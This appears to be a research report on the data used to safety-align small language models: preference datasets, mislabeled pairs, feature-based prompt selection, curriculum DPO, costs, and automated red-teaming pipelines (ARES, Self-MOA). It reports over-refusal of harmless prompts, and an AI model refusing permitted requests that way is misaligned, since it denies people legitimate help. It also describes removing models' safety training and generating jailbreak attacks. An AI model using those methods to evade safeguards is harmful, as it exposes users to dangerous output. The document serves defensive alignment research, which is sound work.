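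PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same group, relies much more on language models. People wrote guidelines and selected 30 example prompts for each of 19 categories of harm, and two models used these to write 77.6% of the prompts. Versions of Alpaca wrote the responses. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 label every response and explain its choice, because human annotators remained inconsistent even after extensive training. 28 annotators then confirmed or changed each label. GPT-4 also did the first quality check, before human inspectors sampled 10% of the data.

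| | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Crowdworkers | Mostly Anthropic's crowdworkers | 77.6% by models, from human examples |
| Responses | Anthropic's models | Alpaca-7B | Three Alpaca models |
| Labels | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | GPT-4, then annotators |
| Agreement | About 63% (researchers and workers) | 82% on safety, 61–62% on rankings | 82–88% (between GPT-4 and groups of staff) |
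| Licence | MIT | CC BY-NC 4.0 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |

The agreement figures are not directly comparable. Annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF saw GPT-4's label and reasoning before they decided, so they may have agreed partly because they all followed the same suggestion.

A small company would need permission to train a product on either of the Peking University datasets, because their CC BY-NC licence does not allow commercial use. Datasets under the MIT licence can be used commercially.

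Greater automation does not seem to have lowered PKU-SafeRLHF's quality. Ji and colleagues trained three models on each of their group's two datasets and compared the results. The models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF won more than 80% of the comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the prompts, responses and labels all differed between the datasets, so we don't know how much GPT-4's labels contributed.

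### When the preferred answer is not the safe one

For DPO to teach safety, the preferred response in a pair should be safe and the rejected one unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label both responses in 92,840 pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Only 10,931 pairs (11.8%) met this condition.

In HH-RLHF, "rejected" often means less helpful, so the rejected response can be the safer of the two. In one pair, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The preferred response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one declines to give the address. Training on this pair with DPO would teach a model to comply.

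GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF to be safe. This may sound as if most of the labels were backwards, but nearly all the preferred responses were safe too. The published percentages are enough to work out how often each combination occurs:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 8% | 16% |
| Safe | Safe | 85% | 2% |
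| Unsafe | Unsafe | 5% | 82% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2% | Under 1% |

About 2% of the HH-RLHF pairs mark the unsafe response as the better one. This error rate is serious because only 10% of the pairs contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, so nearly a fifth of those are wrong. Most of the other pairs have little to do with safety. Kumar and colleagues used 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs, more than all the harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, so the sample must include helpfulness comparisons. The labels in those comparisons serve their intended purpose, but it is a mistake to use them as safety data.

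The usual problem in PKU-SafeRLHF is that both responses are harmful and the label marks the less harmful one as preferred, so DPO on that pair pushes the model towards a harmful answer. The 82% figure may not hold for the whole dataset. Roughly half of the responses are safe according to the dataset's own labels, so either the 43,452 pairs in this check were unusually harmful or GPT-4o-mini applied stricter rules.

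Filtering helps, but the labels have to be good. BeaverTails labels every response as safe or unsafe, and Kumar and colleagues used these labels to build 45,175 pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. They used ordinary DPO to train a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused requests. The trained model still gave harmful answers to 72% of the requests in three safety tests. When they trained on the cleaned mixture of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF instead, the figure was 22%, even though that set is about a quarter of the size. They suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, but the two sets also differ in their prompts and responses. GPT-4o-mini both cleaned the smaller set and scored the results, which may have favoured that set.

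### How many examples are enough?

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, ran an influential early test of how much safety data is needed. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-team data, had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, and reviewed the responses by hand. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions and used LoRA to train two Llama models and one Falcon model on each mixture. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the mixture, made the models much safer without making them noticeably less capable. Models trained on too many safety examples began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

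Bianchi and colleagues tried at most 2,000 safety examples, so this result can't show that over-refusal rises above that number, although later researchers sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The number at which over-refusal rises probably also depends on the rest of the training data. Olmo 3's reasoning model trained on about 90,000 safety examples, which is 45 times as many but only 4% of its SFT data. Olmo's safety data also included harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, whereas the 2,000 examples came only from red-team questions. If words like "kill" appear only in prompts that a model is trained to refuse, the training doesn't teach it that those words can be harmless.

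### Choosing prompts by the features they activate

A few thousand examples may be enough, but only if they are well chosen. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Less is Safer (LIS), a set of 2,400 examples selected using a model's internal workings.

As a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as thousands of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts these numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic, such as biological weapons or copyright law. Li and colleagues used an existing autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B to select prompts as follows:

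1. They ran the model on safety prompts and on ordinary instructions, and recorded which features were active for each prompt.
2. They kept the features that were active in a larger share of the safety prompts than of the ordinary ones.
3. They chose prompts one at a time, always taking the one that added the most new safety features per word:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{\text{safety features in } x \text{ not yet covered}}{\text{number of words in } x}$$

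Dividing by length keeps this method from favouring long prompts, which activate more features. If a 200-word prompt adds 60 new features and a 20-word prompt adds 20, the short prompt ranks higher, with 1 new feature per word against 0.3. In practice, a 17-word question about corporate fraud and legal loopholes ranked 8th, while a 212-word request that repeatedly brought up violent protest ranked 18,773rd.

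The method used 1,200 harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, a machine-generated set of 19,000 examples, and 1,200 prompts from a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. One model rewrote the harmless prompts to sound more dangerous until a guard model flagged them, and another checked that they were still harmless. A professional content reviewer examined 200 of the rewritten prompts and approved 91%.

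Li and colleagues took two models that had no safety training and trained them on LIS and on several larger datasets. The table gives the average share of answers that were unsafe and of harmless prompts that the models refused.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | Qwen3.5 9B: unsafe | Qwen3.5 9B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
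| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

LIS has the best balance if unsafe answers and wrong refusals count equally, but it is less safe than TRIDENT-Edge. On one set of jailbreaks, Qwen gave unsafe answers 26% of the time after training on LIS and 9% after training on all of TRIDENT-Edge. A developer who worries more about unsafe answers than about wrong refusals might reasonably choose TRIDENT-Edge.

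Most of the reduction in over-refusal comes from the harmless half of LIS. After training on 2,400 harmful prompts selected the same way, Llama wrongly refused 56% of harmless requests. Training only on harmless prompts reduced this to 18%, but unsafe answers rose to 27%.

The selection method also helps, though less. In a separate test with 1,200 harmful prompts from another part of TRIDENT, unsafe answers averaged 13.1% with a random sample, 12.2% with a standard clustering method that selects for variety, and 8.9% with feature-based selection. The gain was largest on jailbreaks.

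The scores may also overstate how well LIS prevents over-refusal, which it is meant to do. Its harmless prompts come from a machine-generated collection, and some of the tests contain similar machine-generated prompts. On XSTest, which people wrote, the Llama model trained on LIS wrongly refused 34.8% of safe prompts, compared with 6.4% for the one trained on all of WildJailbreak.

LIS worked on Qwen even though the researchers had selected it using Llama. This is encouraging for small developers because they can reuse a selection that someone else made with a different model.

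### Ordering pairs from easy to hard

Developers can also try to get more from the same examples through curriculum learning, which means training on easy examples before hard ones. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training on about 7,400 of their cleaned pairs.

They measured difficulty separately for each model. The model first answers the prompt without any safety training. A small language encoder then turns this answer and the two responses in the pair into vectors, and the difficulty score is

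$$m = \cos(\text{answer}, \text{safe response}) - \cos(\text{answer}, \text{unsafe response})$$

where the cosine measures how similar two texts are. If the answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.3 to the unsafe one, $m$ is 0.5 and the pair is easy. If the similarities are the other way round, $m$ is −0.5 and the pair is hard.

The method, called Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by this score and divides them into three stages. Within each stage it starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones. The share of pairs available at step $t$ of $T$ is

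$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\tfrac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

with $c_0$ set to 0.01. Half the pairs are available after a quarter of the stage, and the rest enter more slowly. After each stage, the newly trained model replaces the frozen reference model in the DPO loss, so the next stage measures changes from there.

Across three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the average rate of harmful answers on three safety tests fell from 23.5% with ordinary DPO to 9.9%. The average success rate of five jailbreak methods fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 1 to 3 points. Admitting harder pairs gradually, without dividing training into stages, achieved 9.7 points of the 13.6-point drop in harmful answers, so a developer could start with that simpler version.

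Better ordering can make up for some missing data, but not for half of it in every model. Staged-Competence trained on 75% of the pairs beat ordinary DPO trained on all of them, on both Llama and Qwen. With 50% of the pairs, it did so only on Llama. Qwen gave harmful answers 46% of the time, compared with 33% after ordinary DPO on the full set.

The models wrongly refused almost none of XSTest's safe prompts, but this is weak evidence about ordinary chat models. The researchers had deliberately started with versions whose refusals had already been removed, so the models rarely refused anything. With the original versions, harmful answers were already rare and the ordering made little difference. The largest improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%, for Llama on SORRY-Bench. Small models also gained less. In single runs with Qwen3, harmful answers fell by 29 points at 8 billion parameters but by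 only 1.6 points at 1.7 billion.

### A few thousand examples instead of a huge dataset or a loop

These results are good evidence against training on a huge dataset just because it is available. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training Llama on a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge made it almost as safe as training on all 19,000. WildJailbreak was an exception, because the full set worked clearly better on Llama than a small sample, but it still left the model less safe than LIS did. A small developer would probably do well to start with a few thousand examples, about half of them harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If it uses preference pairs, it should also check that the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is not.

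Neither of the 2026 studies compares a compact set with an adaptive pipeline, so it is less clear whether a compact set can replace one. The main reason for doubt is jailbreaks, which remained the weakest area for the models trained on LIS. The CHASE experiments also suggest that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist mainly those attacks. A compact set seems best suited to plain harmful requests. A developer could train on a compact set first, test the model with new jailbreaks, and run an adaptive pipeline only if the model does badly.

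Selection also cannot add a prompt that is missing from the pool. LIS covers 91.7% of the features that a language model identified as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random sample of the same size. But a feature counts only if some prompt in the pool activates it, and Li and colleagues warn that their small set may under-cover extreme scenarios. Ordering the data cannot add missing prompts either. Requests for unqualified professional advice made up 1.3% of the training data used by Kumar and colleagues. Even after Staged-Competence, the models answered 18.7% of these requests harmfully, compared with 2.6% for illegal activity, which made up 26% of the data.

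People can fill such gaps because they know about situations that no existing prompt describes. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, partly to get more varied data. They suspect that experienced workers moved on to more unusual conversations, since the instructions discouraged repetition. But human prompts are not automatically diverse. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the early data for HH-RLHF, and BeaverTails acknowledges that its annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

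Models can add variety to a dataset once people have decided what it should cover. Ji and colleagues found that the mostly machine-written prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF covered a wider range of meanings than those in BeaverTails. But people chose the 19 categories and the 30 examples for each that those prompts were based on, and the researchers say that legal, medical and financial uses would need further labels and help from experts. For a small developer, the most useful human contribution may be a few dozen prompts about harms its own product could cause, since a public dataset is unlikely to include them.

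## What does each kind of data cost?

A few thousand well-chosen examples can make a model much safer, so a small developer needs to know what that many cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2026) make the most direct comparison of human and machine-made ("synthetic") preference data. They gave each kind the same budget in dollars and compared the resulting models. Earlier comparisons usually gave each kind the same number of examples, even though a human example can cost a hundred times as much as a synthetic one.

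The study tested how helpful models were in conversation and how well they summarized forum posts. It did not test safety, so its results may not apply to safety data, though its prices should be a fair guide to what that data costs.

### What the same budget buys

The researchers based the price of a human pair on the red-teaming project of Ganguli and colleagues, which paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000. Dividing this by the number of recorded attacks gives roughly $1.30 to $1.55 per attack, and they chose $1.30. The figure covers only wages. A single comparison cost less, because workers compared two answers at every turn of an attack, but doctors or lawyers would charge far more than crowdworkers did in 2022.

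For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model writes both sides of a short conversation. To vary the topics, it plays a different character each time, drawn from the public collection Persona Hub. It then writes two candidate answers to the last message. Qwen3-32B compares them 32 times, with the order shuffled, and the answer it picks most often is labeled as preferred. Summarization works the same way, except that the model writes a forum post and two summaries. At commercial prices per token, each pair costs $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization.

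| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The team trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) with SFT on the preferred responses and then DPO on the pairs, using LoRA for both. To score each trained model, they gave it 2,048 test prompts and had gpt-oss-20b compare each answer with the preferred answer in an existing human dataset. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

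### Early gains from synthetic data, late gains from human data

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending for helpfulness and the first $100 for summarization. After that, more data did little or made results worse. Olmo's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. The share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a model can learn only a limited amount from one small generator and one judge. They recommend counting broken-off answers during training, because the count is easy to measure and a sharp rise signals that the model needs a full test.

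The best human dataset for helpfulness was Nvidia's HelpSteer3. Up to $1,000 worth of it barely improved the models. $13,000 worth beat the best synthetic result on Llama and Qwen but not on Olmo. The researchers tested no amounts in between on this task, so human data might catch up for considerably less than $13,000.

In summarization, human data did not catch up at all. The human pairs came from TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with competing summaries. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of this data, compared with 72% for synthetic data. Qwen could already summarize before any training, and a small amount of human data made it worse:

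| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate, summarization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The results clearly favour synthetic data for anyone with a few hundred dollars to spend on these tasks. An error in the assumed price of human data would not change this, because the 10,000 human pairs would cost $400 only if each pair cost 4 cents.

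The study is weaker evidence about the value of human judgement, because the datasets differ in much more than who labelled them. TL;DR dates from 2020, so its summaries are years older than the model that wrote the synthetic ones. A developer who hired people today would show them answers from a current model. The scoring also puts TL;DR at a disadvantage. A model that learned to write exactly like TL;DR's preferred summaries would win only about half of its comparisons, because the judge compares it with summaries of the same kind. DPO can raise the win rate above half, but Qwen's 53% and Llama's 59% are not far above it.

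The smallest human datasets also gave the models very little training. Every run made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so 76 human pairs produced about 10 updates in each training stage, while $100 of synthetic data produced about 1,200. More passes through the human data might have helped. Training started from base models, so some of the early gain from synthetic data probably came from learning to answer like an assistant. A developer who starts with a finished chat model has less to gain from this data.

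Finally, one language model labelled the synthetic data and another scored the results. If the two models share biases that people don't have, the scores will unfairly favour synthetic data. Two researchers checked 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summarization. The scoring model's agreement with each researcher was 72% and 76% on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% on summarization. This is somewhat reassuring, but 50 comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

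### Mixing the two kinds

Banerjee and colleagues tried splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Synthetic pairs still outnumbered human ones because they are so cheap. A 95/5 split buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones, and the numbers come close to equal only at 99/1.

On average, none of the mixtures clearly beat the better of the two pure datasets, and some did worse than both. Llama's win rate for summarization was between 52% and 56% with every mixture. The researchers conclude that developers should commit to one source.

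That advice fits the case the researchers tested, in which they combined thousands of general-purpose human pairs with thousands of synthetic ones in one training run. It doesn't rule out adding a few dozen handwritten prompts about harms that the synthetic data misses. The researchers propose testing small amounts of targeted human data.

### Safety needs fewer examples

The price gap matters less when a developer needs fewer pairs. In the helpfulness test, 769 human pairs hardly changed the models. Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples made models much safer when mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions. Refusing harmful requests is a narrower skill than being generally helpful, so it may take less data to teach.

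The compact LIS dataset of Li and colleagues has 2,400 examples. Commissioning that many from people would cost $3,120 at $1.30 each, compared with about $24 at the synthetic price for helpfulness. The ratio is still about 127 to 1, but many small companies could afford $3,120, while they may not be able to afford the $13,000 budget. A few dozen human examples about a particular product would cost less than $100 at this rate, though the people who know the product best may charge more.

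### Judging is the main expense

The phrase "synthetic data" suggests that generating text is what costs money. In this study it cost almost nothing:

| | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the text | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging, 32 votes per pair | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Total | $1,068.23 | $2,124.42 |
| Pairs in the final dataset | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Estimated total with one vote per pair | $48 | $79 |
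| Estimated cost per pair with one vote | $0.0005 | $0.0007 |

Judging accounts for 98.5% of the cost of the helpfulness data. The judge is a larger model and costs $0.59 per million output tokens, compared with $0.08 for the generator. It also produced far more output: 1.3 billion tokens, or about 390 per vote. The generator produced 24 million, including the many conversations that the researchers later filtered out.

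The last two rows are estimates, with the judging cost divided by 32 and the generation cost unchanged. On these estimates, a developer who asked for only one vote could cut the cost of the helpfulness data by about 95%.

The labels would be slightly noisier, since a single vote matched the majority on average 91.9% of the time for helpfulness and 88.1% for summarization. Many of the mismatches are probably on pairs whose answers are about equally good, where the label matters least. Three votes would cost about $114 in total for helpfulness, and the developer could drop the pairs on which the votes split.

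Repeated votes remove only random errors, so a judge that consistently mistakes some kind of harmful answer for a safe one will make the same mistake in all 32 votes. The $1,020 that a developer saves by using one vote would pay for almost 800 human labels at $1.30 each, which could uncover such mistakes. For safety data, the human labels are probably a better use of the money.

Safety labels may be even cheaper. A guard model with 8 billion parameters, like the one in Self-MOA, needs to output little more than "safe" or "unsafe", whereas Qwen3-32B generated several hundred tokens per vote.

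### Training, failed runs and staff

Banerjee and colleagues compare only the cost of data. All the experiments in their project took about 9,650 hours on Nvidia A40 graphics processors (GPUs). At any rental price above 33 cents an hour, that computing time would cost more than the two synthetic datasets combined. But the total covers three models and many budgets, and a developer would need only a few of those runs.

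Cheap data also takes longer to train on, because the same budget buys more of it. For $1,000, a developer gets about 127 times as many synthetic pairs for helpfulness as human ones. The human data, HelpSteer3, has longer conversations, averaging around 1,050 tokens compared with 180 for the synthetic data. But the synthetic data still contains roughly 20 times as much text, and the developer pays to process all of it. Since the gains level off early, it makes sense to buy less data than the budget allows.

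A complete run of ARES, the pipeline that repairs both a reward model and a target model, took Liang and colleagues 13 hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 104 GPU-hours. Finding weaknesses and generating 4,000 samples took nine hours, repairing the reward model two and a half, and training the target model one and a half.

*nvidia a100 pricing*, a comparison by the GPU rental company Thunder Compute, listed an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory at $2.74 an hour from Amazon and $1.99 from Lambda on 27 November 2026. At those prices, a full run of ARES would cost about $285 at Amazon or $207 at Lambda. Booking in advance can be cheaper. The same run would cost $153 at the third-quarter 2026 rates in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, or $230 on cards with 80 gigabytes.

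These prices assume that machines are available to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out in early 2026. Prices have also been rising. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did at the start of 2026.

The nine hours of discovery would cost $197 at Amazon's on-demand price, or about 5 cents per sample. This is nearly five times the price of a synthetic helpfulness pair in the Georgia Tech study, but far less than $1.30. Adaptive data costs more because the pipeline must also test the target model on each prompt.

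The choice of pipeline also affects the cost. Liang and colleagues timed how long ARES and three other red-teaming methods needed to collect 3,000 successful prompts. ARES took 6.75 hours, two others took 8.5 and 12, and APRT, the system on which Self-MOA is based, took 28. On eight A100s at Amazon's price, the APRT run would cost about $614, compared with $148 for ARES. The target model in ARES had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger one would raise these costs.

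A published running time covers only the run that worked, but all three teams also did exploratory work that a developer might have to repeat. Liang and colleagues tried several settings for how strongly ARES should favour attacks that had succeeded, and found that high values made ARES concentrate on too few attacks. Saha and colleagues changed Self-MOA's loss after their first runs produced very large updates. Banerjee and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a few source posts could dominate the summarization data, so they switched to one pair per post. If a developer needs five attempts to get ARES working on a new model, the GPU bill rises from $285 to over $1,400.

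Staff time will often cost more than computing. If an engineer costs a company $75 an hour, the GPU bill for one run of ARES equals less than four hours of the engineer's work, and installing the software, choosing the settings and reading samples of the output will take longer than that. Human data takes staff time too, because someone must write instructions, recruit annotators and check their work. Neither the $1.30 nor the one cent includes staff time.

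### Self-MOA's claim of an 8- to 14-fold saving

Saha and colleagues write in an appendix that Self-MOA reduces the cost of alignment by a factor of 8 to 14 compared with traditional training on human feedback. They give no prices, running times or calculation to support the claim.

The numbers look like a ratio of dataset sizes. The human-supervised dataset in the comparison, from the PKU-SafeRLHF project, had about 70,000 pairs. Self-MOA trained its models in five to eight stages of around 1,000 pairs each, or 5,000 to 8,000 pairs in total, which makes the human-supervised dataset 8.75 to 14 times as large. Elsewhere, the paper reports a 6- to 11-fold saving in data, which implies between 6,400 and 11,700 pairs. Some stages may have had more than 1,000 pairs, which would explain the difference.

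The cost per pair differs greatly here, so the ratio of pairs does not give the ratio of costs. Self-MOA has to generate and score many responses to obtain its pairs, and it also retrains its helper models.

The claimed saving is probably an underestimate for a developer who would otherwise commission human labels. At $1.30 each, 70,000 human pairs would cost $91,000. If a run of Self-MOA costs a few hundred dollars, as a run of ARES does, the saving is more than a hundredfold. A developer who can download PKU-SafeRLHF saves nothing on data, because its human-supervised pairs are free, while automated pairs cost money to generate and judge. Training on fewer pairs saves some computing, but that cost could easily cancel out the saving.

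### Free old data or cheap new data

Few small developers would pay for human data on the scale of the well-known datasets. Commissioning the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF would cost about $57,000 at $1.30 each, but anyone can download them for free. Banerjee and colleagues deliberately use the cost of commissioning similar data again. That is the wrong price for data that already exists, but it is the right one for a company that needs human judgements nobody has published, for example about its own product or in a language that existing datasets barely cover.

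The difference can reverse their result. HelpSteer3's licence permits commercial use, so a developer doesn't have to pay the $13,000 for the 10,000 pairs that overtook synthetic data on two of the three models, and spends money only on training. For many developers, the choice is between free human data that may be several years old and new synthetic data that costs a few dollars or a few hundred.

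Free human data can also make a model worse. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, each pair from the same post, with preferences taken from votes rather than annotators. The preferred comment is the one that got a higher score even though it was posted later and had less time to collect votes. In the Georgia Tech study, training on SHP made the model less helpful than its base model in all three model families.

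Banerjee and colleagues offer several explanations. Reddit users reward jokes and early visibility as well as useful answers, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. Models trained on SHP also produced answers of very uneven length. The researchers had already limited the data to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs with a large difference in score and used one pair per post. These filters didn't close the gap with HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines and compared real assistant responses. The label "human" is therefore a poor guide to quality. Before training on a free dataset, a developer should find out who made the comparisons, what they compared and what instructions they followed.

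Licences can make free data unusable for a company. PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails exclude commercial use, and SHP has no formal licence. Automated pipelines can inherit the same restrictions. The Georgia Tech team plans to release its synthetic data for non-commercial research only, because Persona Hub's licence requires it. Some of Self-MOA's starting prompts come from BeaverTails, so a company would probably have to replace them before using the pipeline for a product.

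A developer can avoid the cost of adaptive discovery when a suitable free dataset exists. Liang and colleagues also trained a model on 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with the same two-stage repair, which skips the nine hours of discovery and saves about $200 per run. That saving is small enough that price alone should rarely decide which data to use, particularly as the ARES data produced the safer model in their tests.

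A developer with less than $200 can keep the old prompts and responses and buy only new labels, as Kumar and colleagues did when they cleaned HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. At the Georgia Tech study's price of about $0.0003 per vote, one vote on each response in all 92,840 pairs would cost less than $60, or about half a cent for each of the 10,931 pairs that Kumar and colleagues kept.

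## Do models trained on automated data turn out safer?

Automated data is only useful if the models trained on it are at least as safe. Two studies from 2026 tested this. Each trained the same small models separately on data from an adaptive pipeline and on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which GPT-4 and human annotators labelled together. In both studies, the models trained on the automated data did better on safety. But each pipeline's inventors ran the test themselves, and the two kinds of data differed in more than who had labelled them.

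### Self-MOA against 70,000 human-supervised pairs

Saha and colleagues used Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). They removed each model's safety training with 15,582 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, then trained two versions of each resulting model, one on about 70,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and the other with Self-MOA.

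The tests included six small "attack sets" with 718 harmful prompts in total, and SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 harmful questions and 5,000 rewritten to get past a model's defences. Two scoring models not used in Self-MOA rated every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

| Test | Self-MOA compared with | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sets | Starting models | 41.2% better | 9.4% worse |
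| Attack sets | PKU-trained models | 17.1% better | 6.75% worse |
| SALAD-Bench | Starting models | 35.0% better | 0.3% better |
| SALAD-Bench | PKU-trained models | 12.3% better | 7.5% better |
| Harmless prompts | PKU-trained models | – | 0.71% better |

The safety scorer rates each answer on a continuous scale, so "17.1% better" refers to a change in the average score, not to 17.1% fewer harmful answers.

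Lower helpfulness on the attack sets may not be a flaw, because a model that obeys a harmful request gets a high helpfulness score. For example, when prompted for an algorithm that denies people housing because of their religion, the starting version of Gemma 2 and the PKU-trained version both write one. The Self-MOA version refuses and suggests judging applicants by income, credit and rental history.

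Gemma 2 also accounts for much of the difference in the averages. Its Self-MOA version was 36.30% safer and 27.23% less helpful than its PKU-trained version. If the published averages give the four models equal weight, the other three were, on average, about 10.7% safer and no less helpful.

Neither kind of training damaged the models' general abilities. The average score across four standard tests of knowledge and language was 55.7% for the starting models, 55.9% after PKU training and 56.1% after Self-MOA. The paper reports a 2.56% improvement over the starting models, but its results table shows about 0.6%.

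### Human raters saw a smaller difference

Saha and colleagues also asked four annotators to rate answers for safety from 1 to 5. Each model answered 30 prompts, and one annotator rated each item.

| Model | Starting version | Self-MOA | PKU-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2.10 | 3.20 | 2.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.43 | 3.83 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.77 | 3.67 | 3.80 |
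| Average | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.24 |
| Average without Gemma 2 | 2.72 | 3.60 | 3.61 |

The paper reports the difference between 3.50 and 3.24 as a 7.94% advantage for Self-MOA. The PKU-trained version got the higher safety score on two of the four models, and the two methods are level without Gemma 2, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that human evaluation confirms Self-MOA's superiority "across all models".

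Training on the PKU data barely changed Gemma 2's safety rating, which rose from 2.10 to 2.13, while the same pairs raised the other three models' ratings by 0.70 to 1.03 points. Something probably went wrong in Gemma 2's training, and an unsuitable setting would explain this better than a fault in the data. Another run with different settings could have tested that explanation.

The ratings are also imprecise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.4 between two averages of 30 ratings each, and occasionally one of 0.8. These chance differences are probably somewhat smaller in practice, since all versions answered the same prompts. Only the gap for Gemma 2 is clearly larger than them. Only one annotator rated each item, so we don't know how much a second would have disagreed.

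The annotators' ratings did not show the loss of helpfulness that the automatic scorer measured. On average, they rated the Self-MOA models 4.53 for helpfulness and the PKU-trained models 4.41. They rated the two versions of Gemma 2 the same, although their automatic scores differed by 27%.

The loss function may also have hurt the PKU-trained models' results. Saha and colleagues trained them with the same multi-objective method as Self-MOA. If that included their modified loss, the models learned mainly from which answer was more helpful, and the more helpful answer in PKU-SafeRLHF can be the harmful one. Ordinary DPO on the dataset's safety labels would have been a fairer test of the annotators' work.

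A cautious reading is that Self-MOA made these models about as safe as the PKU data did, using far fewer pairs. That is a good result for a small developer, but it doesn't show that automated data makes models safer than human-curated data does.

### ARES against 10,800 pairs

The comparison by Liang and colleagues is cleaner. They started with the released Qwen3-1.7B, without removing its refusals, and first trained it for helpfulness. One copy then learned from 10,800 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and another from 4,000 samples that ARES generated by probing the model. Both went through the same two-stage repair.

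| Test | Before safety training | PKU data | ARES data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe answers | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, safe answers | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| RedTeam, safe answers | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 80% | 77% | 82% |

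The ARES model was safer on every safety test, with almost the same rate of over-refusal. It was safer by 14 points even on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, where the other model should have had an advantage. With only 2,000 samples, it gave safe answers to 91% of HarmBench prompts. When Liang and colleagues replaced the model that writes the attacks with one from a different family, the results hardly changed.

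The largest gap is on RedTeam, a test that is not in the paper's list of benchmarks. If its prompts came from ARES, that result mainly shows that a model does well on the kind of attack it was trained on. The other three tests are better evidence.

The scoring rule may favour ARES too. An answer counts as safe only if it scores 0 on the judge's scale, which requires a complete refusal. An answer that engages with the request in a vague or limited way gets a 1 and counts as unsafe, even if nobody could use it to do harm. ARES used the same scoring instructions to identify failures when collecting its training data, so it trained its model on the weaknesses that the final test measures. The PKU pairs were not collected using these instructions.

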